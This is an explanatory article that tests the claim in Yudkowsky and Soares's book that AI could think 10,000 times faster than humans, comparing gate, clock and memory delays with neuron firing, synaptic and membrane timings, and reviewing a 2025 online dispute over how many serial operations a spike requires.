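# Transistor speed, neuron speed and the claim that AI could think 10,000 times faster

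## The claim that machines could think 10,000 times faster

Computers and brains both process information with electrical signals. A transistor, the tiny electrical switch in computer chips, can turn on and off billions of times a second, while a neuron, the kind of brain cell that does most of the brain's signalling, fires at most hundreds of times a second. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this difference that an artificial mind could think far faster than a human one.

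Some well-known older comparisons of brains with computers dealt with the amount of computation rather than the speed of thought. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed many such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. A machine could perform that many and still take longer than a person over each thought, or much less time.

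Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument about speed in Chapter 1 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It is one of several reasons they give for thinking that human brains fall well short of what physics allows. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky has long worked with. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes the book's three parts: a case for why AI is dangerous, a story of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, and a proposal for a treaty to ban further AI progress.

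Yudkowsky and Soares set transistors that switch billions of times a second against unusually fast neurons that spike a hundred times a second. (A spike is the brief electrical pulse, about a millisecond long, that a neuron sends when it fires.) They allow that a machine might need 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, and conclude that even on modern hardware it could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. With one billion standing in for "billions", the sum is:

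speedup = switching rate / (firing rate × operations per spike)

speedup = 1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

The figure of 10,000 is the number of seconds of human thought that the machine would complete in each second of real time. At a billion switches a second, one switch takes a nanosecond, so 1,000 in a row take a microsecond. A neuron that fires 100 times a second leaves 10,000 microseconds between spikes, which is 10,000 times as long.

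Without the allowance of 1,000 operations per spike, the ratio would be ten million, so a machine that needed a chain of ten million operations per spike would think at human speed. Changing any input by some factor moves the speedup up or down by the same factor. Ten times as many operations per spike would cut it to 1,000, and a firing rate ten times lower would raise it to 100,000. The formula leaves out the size of the machine, the number of neurons and the time that signals spend in wires.

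### What the authors add online

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the figure in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They say it concerns how fast a machine, whatever it is made of, could in principle do human-like thinking, and they treat today's transistors as a minimum for what physics permits. They deny that it predicts how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take, let alone one that went down to proteins or atoms.

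They start from a deliberately crude model in which each neuron is either firing or not. An engineer could store the pattern of firing neurons in a large bank of transistors and hard-wire the rules that turn one pattern into the next. Such a device would run at transistor speed. But they doubt that it could do what a brain does, because firing is not always all-or-nothing and spikes rise and fall at different rates. It also couldn't learn, since its rules are fixed.

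The 1,000 operations allow for some of this missing detail. The paper assumes that hundreds of transistors together represent the firing state of one neuron, and that they change state 1,000 times in series whenever the neuron spikes. Its example is a pulse whose strength depends on 999 interactions along its route, each of which affects the next. It describes these assumptions as very generous. If 300 transistors each change state 1,000 times, one spike takes 300,000 switching events, but the speedup is still 10,000 because the transistors change together and only the length of the sequence enters the formula.

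The authors' figure of 1,000 operations covers encoding what a spike passes on, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron spikes. They acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation. They write that they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain for it, with as much as possible hard-wired, needed well over a thousand switches, since biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. This is a reasoned hunch rather than an estimate. If it is right and the missing computation adds a second chain of 1,000, the speedup falls to 5,000, which would hardly affect the book's argument. If the missing chain runs to a million, the speedup falls to about 10.

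### How a neuron receives, sums and sends

The human brain has around 100 billion neurons. According to Carlsmith's account for Open Philanthropy, a typical neuron has three main parts: the dendrites, branches that receive signals; the soma, or cell body; and the axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The axon splits into many endings, and each forms a synapse, a junction across a very narrow gap, with another cell, usually at a dendrite. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

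Every neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the axon ending can release chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. These bind to receptors on the receiving cell, opening channels in its membrane that slightly raise or lower its voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight. The small changes from many synapses combine, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, other channels open, charged atoms rush in, and the neuron fires its own spike, which travels down the axon to the next synapses.

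One spike therefore causes thousands of separate events, one at each synapse it reaches. Counting operations per spike gives a very different number from counting operations per spike through a synapse, and the two are easy to confuse. Carlsmith estimates the computation at the synapses separately from the computation for the "firing decision", which is the whole mapping from the signals a neuron receives to the spikes it sends. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the computation for the firing decision.

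In the simplest account, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. This account may leave out too much. Dendrites may do some processing themselves, synaptic weights change as the brain learns, and neurons also exchange slower chemical signals and direct electrical ones. It is unclear how much of this a machine would have to copy. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

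### How transistors add up to arithmetic

The University of Illinois' *Processor Hardware* compares a transistor to a valve. A voltage on one wire opens or closes the path for current between two others. A few transistors together make a logic gate, which computes its output from its inputs by a fixed rule. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A designer can build any arithmetic or logic operation by connecting enough gates.

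The simplest circuit for addition adds binary digits from right to left, much as people do on paper, and each column needs the carry from the column before. The gates for all the columns sit side by side on the chip, but the last column doesn't settle on the right answer until the carry has passed through all the others.

A clock keeps such circuits in step. Registers, small circuits that hold a value, take in a new value only when the clock ticks. Between ticks, signals travel through the gates from one set of registers to another. The time between ticks, called a clock cycle, must be long enough for the slowest route through the gates, the critical path, so it usually equals the sum of the wire and switching delays along that route, according to WikiChip's *Clock Cycle*. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2010) list "reduce the number of gate levels" among the tricks for a shorter cycle. The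 transistors in a chip that runs a billion cycles a second therefore switch in much less than a billionth of a second, because several of them must switch one after another within each cycle.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A single FLOP uses a lot of hardware. In *Zahlen, bitte! The Pentium contains a complicated circuit to multiply by three*, the computer historian Ken Shirriff examined Intel's 1993 Pentium processor and found thousands of transistors in a circuit that only multiplies by three. That circuit is a small part of the chip's floating-point multiplier.

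For a whole chip, Carlsmith uses the V100, a processor common in AI work at the time. It has about 20 billion transistors, ticks about a billion times a second and performs about 100 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying transistors by ticks per second and dividing by FLOP/s gives roughly 200,000 transistor-ticks per FLOP. This overstates the switching inside one multiplication, since it counts every transistor at every tick, even when idle, and many transistors store or move data rather than calculate. By the same figures, the V100 completes about 100,000 FLOPs per clock cycle, which is possible only because a great many arithmetic units work in parallel.

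### Chains of steps and piles of steps

Teachers of computer design often use laundry to explain the difference between latency, the time one load takes from start to finish, and throughput, the rate at which loads are finished. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, a washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. A student who finishes each load before starting the next has a latency of 90 minutes and finishes one load every 90 minutes. A student who washes the next load while the last one dries finishes a load every 60 minutes, which raises throughput by 50%, but latency rises to 120 minutes because each load has to wait for the dryer.

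With a hundred washers and a hundred dryers, the student could finish a hundred loads in 90 minutes, but no single load would finish sooner, because clothes must be washed before they are dried. The hundred loads take 200 operations, but their serial depth, the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before, is two.

Processors overlap their work in the same way, which is called pipelining. In the University of Illinois text's example, a chip divides two numbers in 64 steps, one for each binary digit of the answer, and can have 63 other divisions under way when it finishes one. It can therefore produce an answer at every step, even though each answer takes 64 steps. The overlap does not make a single instruction finish faster, according to the lecture notes in the University of San Francisco's *Processor Pipelining* (2025).

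Computer scientists call the total number of operations the work, W, and the serial depth the span, S. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) shows that if each operation takes one unit of time and the machine has P processors, the computation takes at least W/P, because the processors can at best share the work evenly. It also takes at least S, because adding processors doesn't shorten the chain of dependent operations. A scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run will finish within W/P + S.

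Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs to add. This takes 1,023 additions, which a single adder has to do one after another. With 512 adders, a machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after 10 rounds. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the span is 10 rounds. Combining the inputs from a neuron's thousands of synapses therefore need not take thousands of sequential steps, and to that extent the hunch about firing decisions is reasonable. Extra hardware soon stops helping when the steps depend on one another. The University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* shows that if a tenth of a computation is serial, even infinitely many processors can speed it up at most tenfold.

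In these terms, the 1,000 in the book's formula is a span. The formula leaves out W/P, so Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume a machine with enough hardware to do all the parallel work at once. On a machine of fixed size, W/P can be far larger than S, and the time a thought takes then depends mainly on the total number of operations. Looking only at throughput can also mislead, because it leaves out the span. A data centre that ran a million artificial minds at human speed would complete a million seconds of thinking every second, but none of those minds would answer a question any sooner than a person.

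The phrase "transistor operations" is ambiguous, and readers of the book have disagreed about what it counts. A chain of a thousand switches, one after another, takes about a microsecond at the book's speed. A thousand clock cycles contain a chain of several thousand switches, while a thousand switching events in total would probably not complete one floating-point multiplication. The supplement shows that the phrase refers to a chain. Whether 10,000 is the right figure for a chain, and whether a chain is the right thing to count for a machine that someone could build, depends first on the two speeds in the formula.

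## Choosing a speed for the transistor and a speed for the neuron

The book's formula uses one speed for the chip and one for the neuron, but both can be measured in several ways. On a modern chip, a logic gate switches in about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the clock ticks every 200 to 1,000 picoseconds, and a processor waits around 100 nanoseconds for a number from main memory. The slowest of these takes 10,000 times as long as the fastest, so the choice of chip speed alone can change the answer by as much as the whole speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Neuron timings vary even more, since a spike can last only a third of a millisecond, while an average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may go six seconds without firing.

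### Gates, clocks and memory

A gate can't switch instantly because it has to move electric charge. The wire at its output and the transistors at the far end of that wire store a little charge, and the current that fills or drains this store must pass through a transistor that resists the flow. The delay is roughly the resistance times the capacitance, which measures how much charge the store holds per volt. Fair round numbers for a small modern transistor are 10,000 ohms and 10⁻¹⁵ farads:

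gate delay = 10,000 ohms × 10⁻¹⁵ farads = 10⁻¹¹ seconds = 10 picoseconds

The clock runs slower because signals must pass through a chain of gates between ticks. At 3 GHz, or three billion ticks a second, a cycle lasts 333 picoseconds. That is long enough for at most 33 gates in a row, and fewer once wire and register delays are included. The book's billion switches a second is therefore closer to a clock rate than to the speed of a transistor.

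Clock rates climbed from about 60 MHz in Intel's first Pentium of 1993 to 3.8 GHz in its Pentium 4 of 2004, and then nearly stopped. Most processors now run at 1 to 5 GHz, and the fastest desktop chips only briefly pass 6. The obstacle was heat. When a circuit charges a capacitance C to a voltage V and empties it again, f times a second, it gives off heat at a rate of about

power = C × V² × f

For decades, each new generation of transistors was about 0.7 times as wide as the last. Capacitance and voltage fell in the same proportion, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast, so the power per transistor halved (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many fitted into the same area, so each square millimetre gave off no more heat than before.

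In the mid-2000s engineers had to stop lowering the voltage, because transistors leak some current even when off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts cut from the threshold at which they turn on. With the voltage stuck near one volt, making transistors smaller and faster again would have left the power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1) and doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers instead held clock rates down and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which raises throughput but does not speed up a single chain of steps.

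Main memory is slower still, and Delbruck and Liu (2019) explain why in *Data-Driven Neuromorphic DRAM-based CNN and RNN Accelerators*. The cheap kind, DRAM, holds each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. To read the bit, the chip releases this charge onto a much larger sensing circuit at the end of a column of hundreds of cells, which needs time to settle. The chip senses a whole row of bits at once and can then deliver them quickly, but in one common type of DRAM, jumping from row to row is about 50 times slower. Memory with at least six transistors per bit avoids the wait but takes up about 20 times the area. A program can hide much of the delay if the numbers it will need are known in advance, but if each request depends on the result of the previous one, the processor has to wait every time.

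### The fastest neurons

Some human neurons can fire several times as often as the 100 spikes a second that the book calls unusually fast. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports how fast such neurons fired in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. Fast-spiking neurons inhibit other cells and make up a third or more of the cortex's inhibitory neurons. The researchers injected each cell with half-second pulses of current, raising the current until the spikes became too small to count, and noted the highest rate the cell reached. Across 92 human cells, the highest rate averaged 338 spikes a second and ranged from 191 to 641. The average was 453 a second when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. The 13 cells from patients without epilepsy reached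 similar rates, so epilepsy probably doesn't explain the result.

The limit comes from the channels in the cell's membrane. During a spike, sodium channels open and let charge in. They then shut, while potassium channels let charge out and bring the voltage back down. The neuron can't fire another full spike until the voltage has fallen and the sodium channels have recovered. Fast-spiking neurons have a family of potassium channels, Kv3, that open and close unusually quickly. These neurons' spikes averaged only 0.27 milliseconds wide, and the cells with the narrowest spikes tended to fire fastest.

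Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite other cells and fire more slowly than fast-spiking cells. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that human pyramidal cells kept up with 20 electrical pulses a second, but at 50 or 100 their firing soon dropped back to about the rate they had shown at 20. Fast-spiking cells kept up at all three rates. In living brains, neurons can fire somewhat faster for short periods, and Lennie notes in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) that they can reach 100 spikes a second in monkeys performing a task. So 100 is high for a pyramidal cell but less than a third of 338, the average maximum for a fast-spiking cell. Using 338 instead of 100 in the book's formula cuts the speedup from 10,000 to about 3,000.

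### What the brain can afford on average

Lennie calculated the average firing rate of the human cortex from its energy supply. Cells pay for their work with molecules of ATP, which they make from glucose, and the cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ of these molecules a minute. Roughly half go to the pumps that move charged atoms across cell membranes. The pumps spend most of their share on keeping resting cells at the right voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for undoing the effects of spikes. Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons:

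spikes per neuron per minute = 3.9 × 10²⁰ / (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9

That is 0.16 spikes a second, or one every six seconds. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once, all so that spikes would use less energy or the energy budget would be larger, the figure rose only to 0.94. An average of 100 spikes a second would require 79 times the normal energy, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. The brain's energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so only a few neurons can be busy at once. Lennie estimates that the budget allows 1 neuron in 312 to fire at 50 spikes a second if all the others stay silent.

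Other estimates of the average are somewhat higher but still far below the peak. Delbruck and Liu estimate about 1 spike a second from the whole brain's power consumption. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. It also notes that electrodes tend to miss quiet cells, so averages from recordings may be about ten times too high.

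Dividing a billion ticks a second by an average of 0.16 spikes a second gives a ratio of about six billion. This ratio is a poor guide to the speed of thought, because the average measures how often the brain uses a neuron rather than how quickly the neuron can respond. A fire alarm that rings once a year still goes off within seconds of the smoke. Delbruck and Liu point out that a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives 10,000 signals a second, so it can time its own rare spikes far more precisely than to the nearest second. The average rate is useful for estimating the total number of operations a brain performs.

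### From one neuron to the next

A signal on its way from one neuron to the next loses time in the axon, at the synapse and in the receiving cell.

Each stretch of an axon's membrane has to charge up from the stretch before it. Many axons have a fatty wrapping, myelin, that lets the spike skip from one gap in the wrapping to the next. According to Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), myelin speeds up transmission but increases errors. Even with myelin, axons carry spikes at no more than 120 metres a second, according to a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. At that speed, a spike takes 0.8 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. In a thin axon without myelin, at around 1 metre a second, it takes 100 milliseconds. Bostrom compares axons with light, which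 is 2.5 million times as fast. Signals in cables and glass fibres travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which is still more than 1.5 million times as fast as the fastest axon. Wiring delays do add up in a large machine, though.

When a spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the axon ending, which then releases the neurotransmitter. The whole crossing takes about a millisecond at the fastest synapses, according to the neurobiologist Liqun Luo in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). Luo notes that some neurons connect electrically, without a chemical messenger, and can pass signals on faster, and that events inside a single dendrite can also be faster.

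The receiving cell then has to charge up, as the output of a gate does. In the human cells that Wang and colleagues recorded, the membrane's resistance averaged about 190 million ohms and its capacitance 64 × 10⁻¹² farads. Multiplying the two gives an estimated delay of 12 milliseconds. The actual delay, which neuroscientists call the membrane time constant, averaged 10 milliseconds in the same cells. It is the time the voltage takes to go about 63% of the way to its final value after a steady current begins. The resistance is high because charged atoms can cross the fatty membrane only through channels, and the capacitance is high because a neuron has so much surface. The resistance is 19,000 times that of the transistor above and the capacitance is 64,000 times as large, so the membrane responds about a billion times more slowly than the gate.

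A neuron doesn't always need the full 10 milliseconds, however. Strong input can carry the voltage over the threshold sooner. Input that opens many channels at once also lowers the resistance, which shortens the time constant. This is part of why spikes became more precisely timed in the model in *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*. Leaving long axons aside, 1 to 10 milliseconds per neuron is a reasonable range. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that whatever the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence, which falls at the slow end of this range.

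### Which ratio to use

The table divides the duration of each brain event by the duration of each step on a chip. It uses a clock cycle of one nanosecond, as the book in effect does. A 5 GHz clock would multiply the ratios in the clock-cycle column by five.

| Event in the brain | Time | Against one gate (10 ps) | Against one clock cycle (1 ns) | Against one memory fetch (100 ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
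| Width of a fast-spiking cell's spike | 0.27 ms | 27 million | 270,000 | 2,700 |
| Crossing the fastest synapses | 1 ms | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Gap between spikes at 338 a second | 3 ms | 300 million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Gap between spikes at 100 a second | 10 ms | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Membrane time constant | 10 ms | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Gap between spikes at 0.16 a second | 6 s | 600 billion | 6 billion | 60 million |

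To learn how fast a signal can pass through a circuit, one should compare the delay between a neuron's input and output with the delay through one stage of hardware. The neuron's delay is 1 to 10 milliseconds, which is one million to ten million times as long as a clock cycle. The book's 100 spikes a second is too low for a neuron's fastest firing rate, but it implies 10 milliseconds per step. That is defensible as the time a signal takes to get through a neuron, which is the quantity that belongs in the formula. Allowing 1,000 operations per spike reduces the ratio to a speedup of 1,000 to 10,000, so the book's figure is at the top of that range.

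The choice of transistor speed matters more. Yudkowsky and Soares count a chain of switches in their supplement, and a thousand gates in a row would take only 10 nanoseconds. That would be a million times faster than a 10-millisecond neuron, and a hundred times the speedup the book claims, but only a hard-wired circuit with very short wires and no clock pauses could reach it. A machine that had to wait for main memory at each of the thousand steps would take 100 microseconds per spike, which is a speedup of 100.

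### How earlier writers chose

The comparison is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) considered whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and estimated that the parts of a computer most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, an article written when computers used vacuum tubes, gives the same figure. Turing treated the advantage as a "margin of safety" that could absorb many kinds of losses of speed, and didn't infer that machines would think faster than people. The book's 1,000 operations per spike are one such loss, and in 1950 they would have used up the whole margin and left a machine thinking at human speed.

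In lectures left unfinished at his death in 1957, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that vacuum tubes and transistors were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons. By his figures, a signal crossed a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but a neuron that had just fired was fatigued and needed about 15 milliseconds before it could respond normally again. He used the longer time because he thought a machine's efficiency depended more on how soon each part was ready for normal use again. His figures for vacuum tubes and transistors, a ten-millionth to a millionth of a second, also include recovery. The comparison is fair for parts in constant use, but a single signal passing through a circuit doesn't have to wait for the neurons behind it to recover. With the synapse time, his estimate would have been a few hundred to a few thousand times faster.

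Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is about the speed of a whole mind. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person and acquires molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, in about a week. He writes that the week would hold some 19,500 years of thought for the AI, though it sounds quick to a human with "200Hz neurons". A neuron firing 200 times a second leaves 5 milliseconds between spikes, so the AI would have 5 nanoseconds to do the work of each spike, which is enough for ten cycles of a 2 GHz processor, or 500 gates in a row. The 2025 book, which allows 1,000 operations, claims a speedup a hundred times smaller.

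Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares a 2 GHz processor with neurons that fire at a peak rate of 200 Hz, a ratio of ten million. Luo, in Nautilus, gets the same ratio from a computer that does 10 billion additions a second and neurons that spike at most 1,000 times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares also get it, from a chip speed of a billion per second and a neuron speed of 100. The agreement is partly luck, because the chip speeds and the neuron speeds each vary by a factor of ten and the differences cancel.

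Luo's comparison also mixes throughput with latency. A personal computer reaches 10 billion additions a second only by doing several at once, because its clock doesn't tick that often. If each addition had to wait for the one before, a 3 GHz processor would do about 3 billion a second, and the ratio would be three million. Luo is mainly interested in why such slow parts work so well together. A professional tennis player can return a 160-mile-an-hour serve within a few hundred milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, that is time for at most a few hundred neurons in a row, so the brain has to do most of its processing in parallel.

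## Counting the steps that must follow one another in each spike

The remaining number in the book's formula is 1,000 transistor operations per spike. Most of the public argument over the 10,000-fold speedup has been about this number, and much of that argument arose because people were counting different things.

### Three readings of "1,000 transistor operations"

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make clear that they mean a sequence of switches, which takes a microsecond at the switching speed the book gives.

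Readers who know processors may count clock cycles instead. At a billion cycles a second, 1,000 cycles also take a microsecond, so the speedup is again 10,000, but the machine does much more in that time. On a 3 GHz chip, 1,000 cycles can contain a chain of up to 33,000 switches.

The phrase could also mean all the switching events that a spike requires, including simultaneous ones. In that case 1,000 is far too low, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-digit binary numbers has about 20,000 transistors. We also can't calculate a speedup from the total without knowing the size of the machine.

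### The dispute of September and October 2025

The argument began on X soon after the book came out, when the pseudonymous poster EigenGender called the passage an "egregious error". EigenGender thought serial computation was the wrong measure and expected the total computation behind a spike to be much higher than the book's note implied. EigenGender was objecting to counting a chain at all, not claiming that the chain is longer than 1,000 steps.

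Max Harms, a novelist who also writes on AI alignment, posted the objection on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and asked what was wrong with the passage. Harms agreed that on a machine of a given size, twice as much arithmetic takes twice as long. But a large enough machine can do all the parallel work at once, so a more complicated synapse needs more hardware rather than more time. Harms asked whether it was obvious that one neuron needs more than 1,000 operations done one after another.

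One commenter, who had earlier called the book's claim "utterly false", accepted in the LessWrong discussion that AIs could run quite a bit faster than people. The commenter objected only that comparing transistors with neurons didn't establish this, and later withdrew the objection, crediting Max H (a pseudonymous LessWrong user, not Max Harms). Max H had defended the book's conclusion mainly by comparing the power densities of brains and chips, so the withdrawal isn't much evidence about the figure of 1,000.

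A data analyst at the research group Epoch AI, who posts as justjoshinyou13, thought the commenter had been wrong to withdraw and argued that the true number was probably well over 1,000 and could be in the billions. A low estimate of the brain's computation is one FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 1,000 FLOPs per spike. Each FLOP takes many transistor operations, and at 20,000 transistors per multiplication the total is 20 million. More synapses or more arithmetic at each one could raise it to billions.

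This is reasonable as a total but not as an estimate of the chain, because the 1,000 FLOPs take place at different synapses and can happen at the same time. Harms similarly replied that only the number of serial steps mattered, especially on specialised chips. Max H suggested that the "1,000" counted operations, each of which could involve any number of transistors, so the authors in effect meant clock cycles. That isn't quite what the supplement describes, but it leads to the same 10,000, and the analyst could see the point.

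The discussion then turned to the size of the machine. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, has about as many transistors as the brain has neurons. One transistor per neuron is far too few to do all of a brain's work in parallel, and another commenter's estimate, based on the time a GPU takes to multiply a large matrix, supported the same conclusion. EigenGender's complaint about total computation is therefore a good objection to a 10,000-fold speedup on one of today's chips, but a weak objection to a claim about the shortest possible chain of sequential steps.

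Several of the participants had in mind a LessWrong post by the researcher Ege Erdil, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil points out that no useful computation on a GPU finishes in a single nanosecond cycle. On Nvidia's A100, even accessing the L1 cache, a small memory close to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 cycles. Commenters answered that a neuron doesn't complete any useful thinking in one firing interval either, and that for a fixed circuit, a clock 1,000 times slower makes the whole computation exactly 1,000 times slower. Erdil's warning is a good reason not to treat one cycle as one step of thought, but anyone estimating the length of a chain of steps can include the 30 cycles.

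### The chain for a simple neuron

Suppose a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A machine that adds in pairs, as in the earlier example with 1,024 inputs, can sum 1,000 inputs in 10 rounds. It needs 14 rounds for 10,000 inputs, because 13 rounds can sum at most 8,192.

Each addition is itself a chain of gates. In the simplest adder, the carry passes through about two gates per column, or 64 gates for numbers with 32 binary digits. (If each weight has 16 digits, the sum of 10,000 weights fits into 30 digits.) Faster adders determine whether a carry entering a block of two columns would come out at the other end, then combine pairs of blocks to determine the same for blocks of four, eight, 16 and 32. These five rounds take two gates each. With one gate before and one after, the whole addition takes about 12 gates in sequence.

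The machine doesn't need to multiply in this simple case, because a spike has either arrived at a synapse or not, and a single layer of gates can let the synapse's weight through or block it. Testing the threshold takes one more addition, since the machine can subtract the threshold from the total and check the sign.

The spike must also reach all its targets. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, noted that a unit in the brain can connect to thousands of others, while a part of a conventional chip rarely fed even six. A designer can get around this limit by adding layers of gates that only pass the signal on. If each gate feeds six others, four layers reach 1,296 targets and six reach 46,656.

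| Stage | Gates in a row, 1,000 synapses | Gates in a row, 10,000 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the spike to its targets | 4 | 6 |
| Let through the weights of active synapses | 1 | 1 |
| Add the weights in pairs | 10 × 12 = 120 | 14 × 12 = 168 |
| Test the threshold | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 137 | 187 |

The book's figure of 1,000 is about seven times the total for 1,000 synapses and five times the total for 10,000. Some of these gates contain two transistor stages in a row, but doubling every entry to allow for this still gives only 274 and 374. Even with the slow 64-gate adders, the totals are 709 and 967.

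A chain of 137 gates takes 1.4 nanoseconds at 10 picoseconds per gate. A real machine couldn't run that fast, because a signal needs about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of wire. At the book's figure of one nanosecond per switch, the chain takes 137 nanoseconds, and a metre of wire adds only a few per cent.

Counting clock cycles gives a similar answer. Max H put a floating-point multiplication at around eight cycles. If every addition also takes eight, and every step waits another 30 for the cache, each step takes 38 cycles. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs one multiplication, ten additions and a threshold test in a row, which is 12 steps or 456 cycles. With 10,000 inputs it needs 16 steps, or 608 cycles. Both totals are within 1,000 cycles, but only on a machine with 1,000 or 10,000 multipliers for each neuron.

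Real neurons may do more than add. If separate branches of the dendrites process their own inputs before the cell body combines the results, the machine needs several rounds like the one in the table. Researchers have imitated a detailed model of a cortical neuron with an artificial network of five to eight layers. At one round of 137 gates per layer, eight layers take about 1,100 gates in sequence, not counting multiplications. That is a little over the book's allowance, but it fits the book's guess that the chain for a firing decision need not be well over a thousand switches. However, the network has to run again for every millisecond of simulated time.

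### Once per spike or once per time step

The 10,000-fold figure assumes that a machine does its serial work once for each spike. But between spikes, a neuron's voltage drifts, its channels open and close, and inputs keep arriving. Programs that simulate neurons usually divide time into short steps, typically 0.1 to 1 millisecond long, and update every neuron at the end of each step.

Even the crude device in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works this way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much simulated time passes between one pattern of firing neurons and the next, and the speedup depends heavily on that interval:

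speedup = simulated time per update / (operations in series per update × time per operation)

With a nanosecond per operation, 1,000 operations per spike and 100 spikes a second:

speedup = 10 milliseconds / (1,000 × 1 nanosecond) = 10,000

With 1,000 operations for every time step of 0.1 milliseconds:

speedup = 0.1 milliseconds / (1,000 × 1 nanosecond) = 100

The table gives the speedup for other combinations, still at a nanosecond per operation.

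| Operations in series per update | One update per 10 ms | One update per 1 ms | One update per 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 73,000 | 7,300 | 730 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Allowing 1,000 sequential operations for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, or 100,000 for every 10 milliseconds, is much more generous than the book's allowance. A simple neuron model needs far fewer than 1,000 per step. But the speedup could still be lower than 100, because a detailed neuron model could need both short steps and long chains of operations.

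#### Does the exact time of a spike matter?

An engineer could safely use long time steps if only a neuron's firing rate carried information, or if the brain had a common clock that made neurons fire in step. Feldman and colleagues leaned towards the firing-rate view, arguing that one neuron sends another only a few bits at a time because the range of firing rates is narrow and the brain is too noisy for signals that depend on precise timing. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) gives a figure of about five bits for a neuron firing 100 times a second, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet. If that is right, the "hundreds of transistors" that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a neuron's firing state are far more than enough.

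Hearing is an exception because people locate sounds partly by the difference in arrival time at the two ears, which Hardy and Buonomano (2016), in *Neurocomputational models of interval and pattern timing*, put on the order of microseconds. A simulation that advanced the whole brain one microsecond at a time, with 1,000 operations per step, would run no faster than a person. It would also be wasteful, since only a specialised part of the brain needs such precision. Hardy and Buonomano write that the brain's handling of time is most sophisticated between tens of milliseconds and a few seconds, the range that matters for speech and music.

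A machine can also keep precise times without short steps, by storing the time of each spike as a number. In a simple model, a neuron's voltage drifts back towards its resting level by a fixed proportion in each unit of time. If V is the distance from rest and τ is the membrane time constant, then after a gap of length t without input:

V(after) = V(before) × e^(−t/τ)

With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, 61% of the voltage difference is left after 5 milliseconds. One multiplication calculates the decay between two inputs, however far apart they are, so the machine only has to update the neuron when an input arrives.

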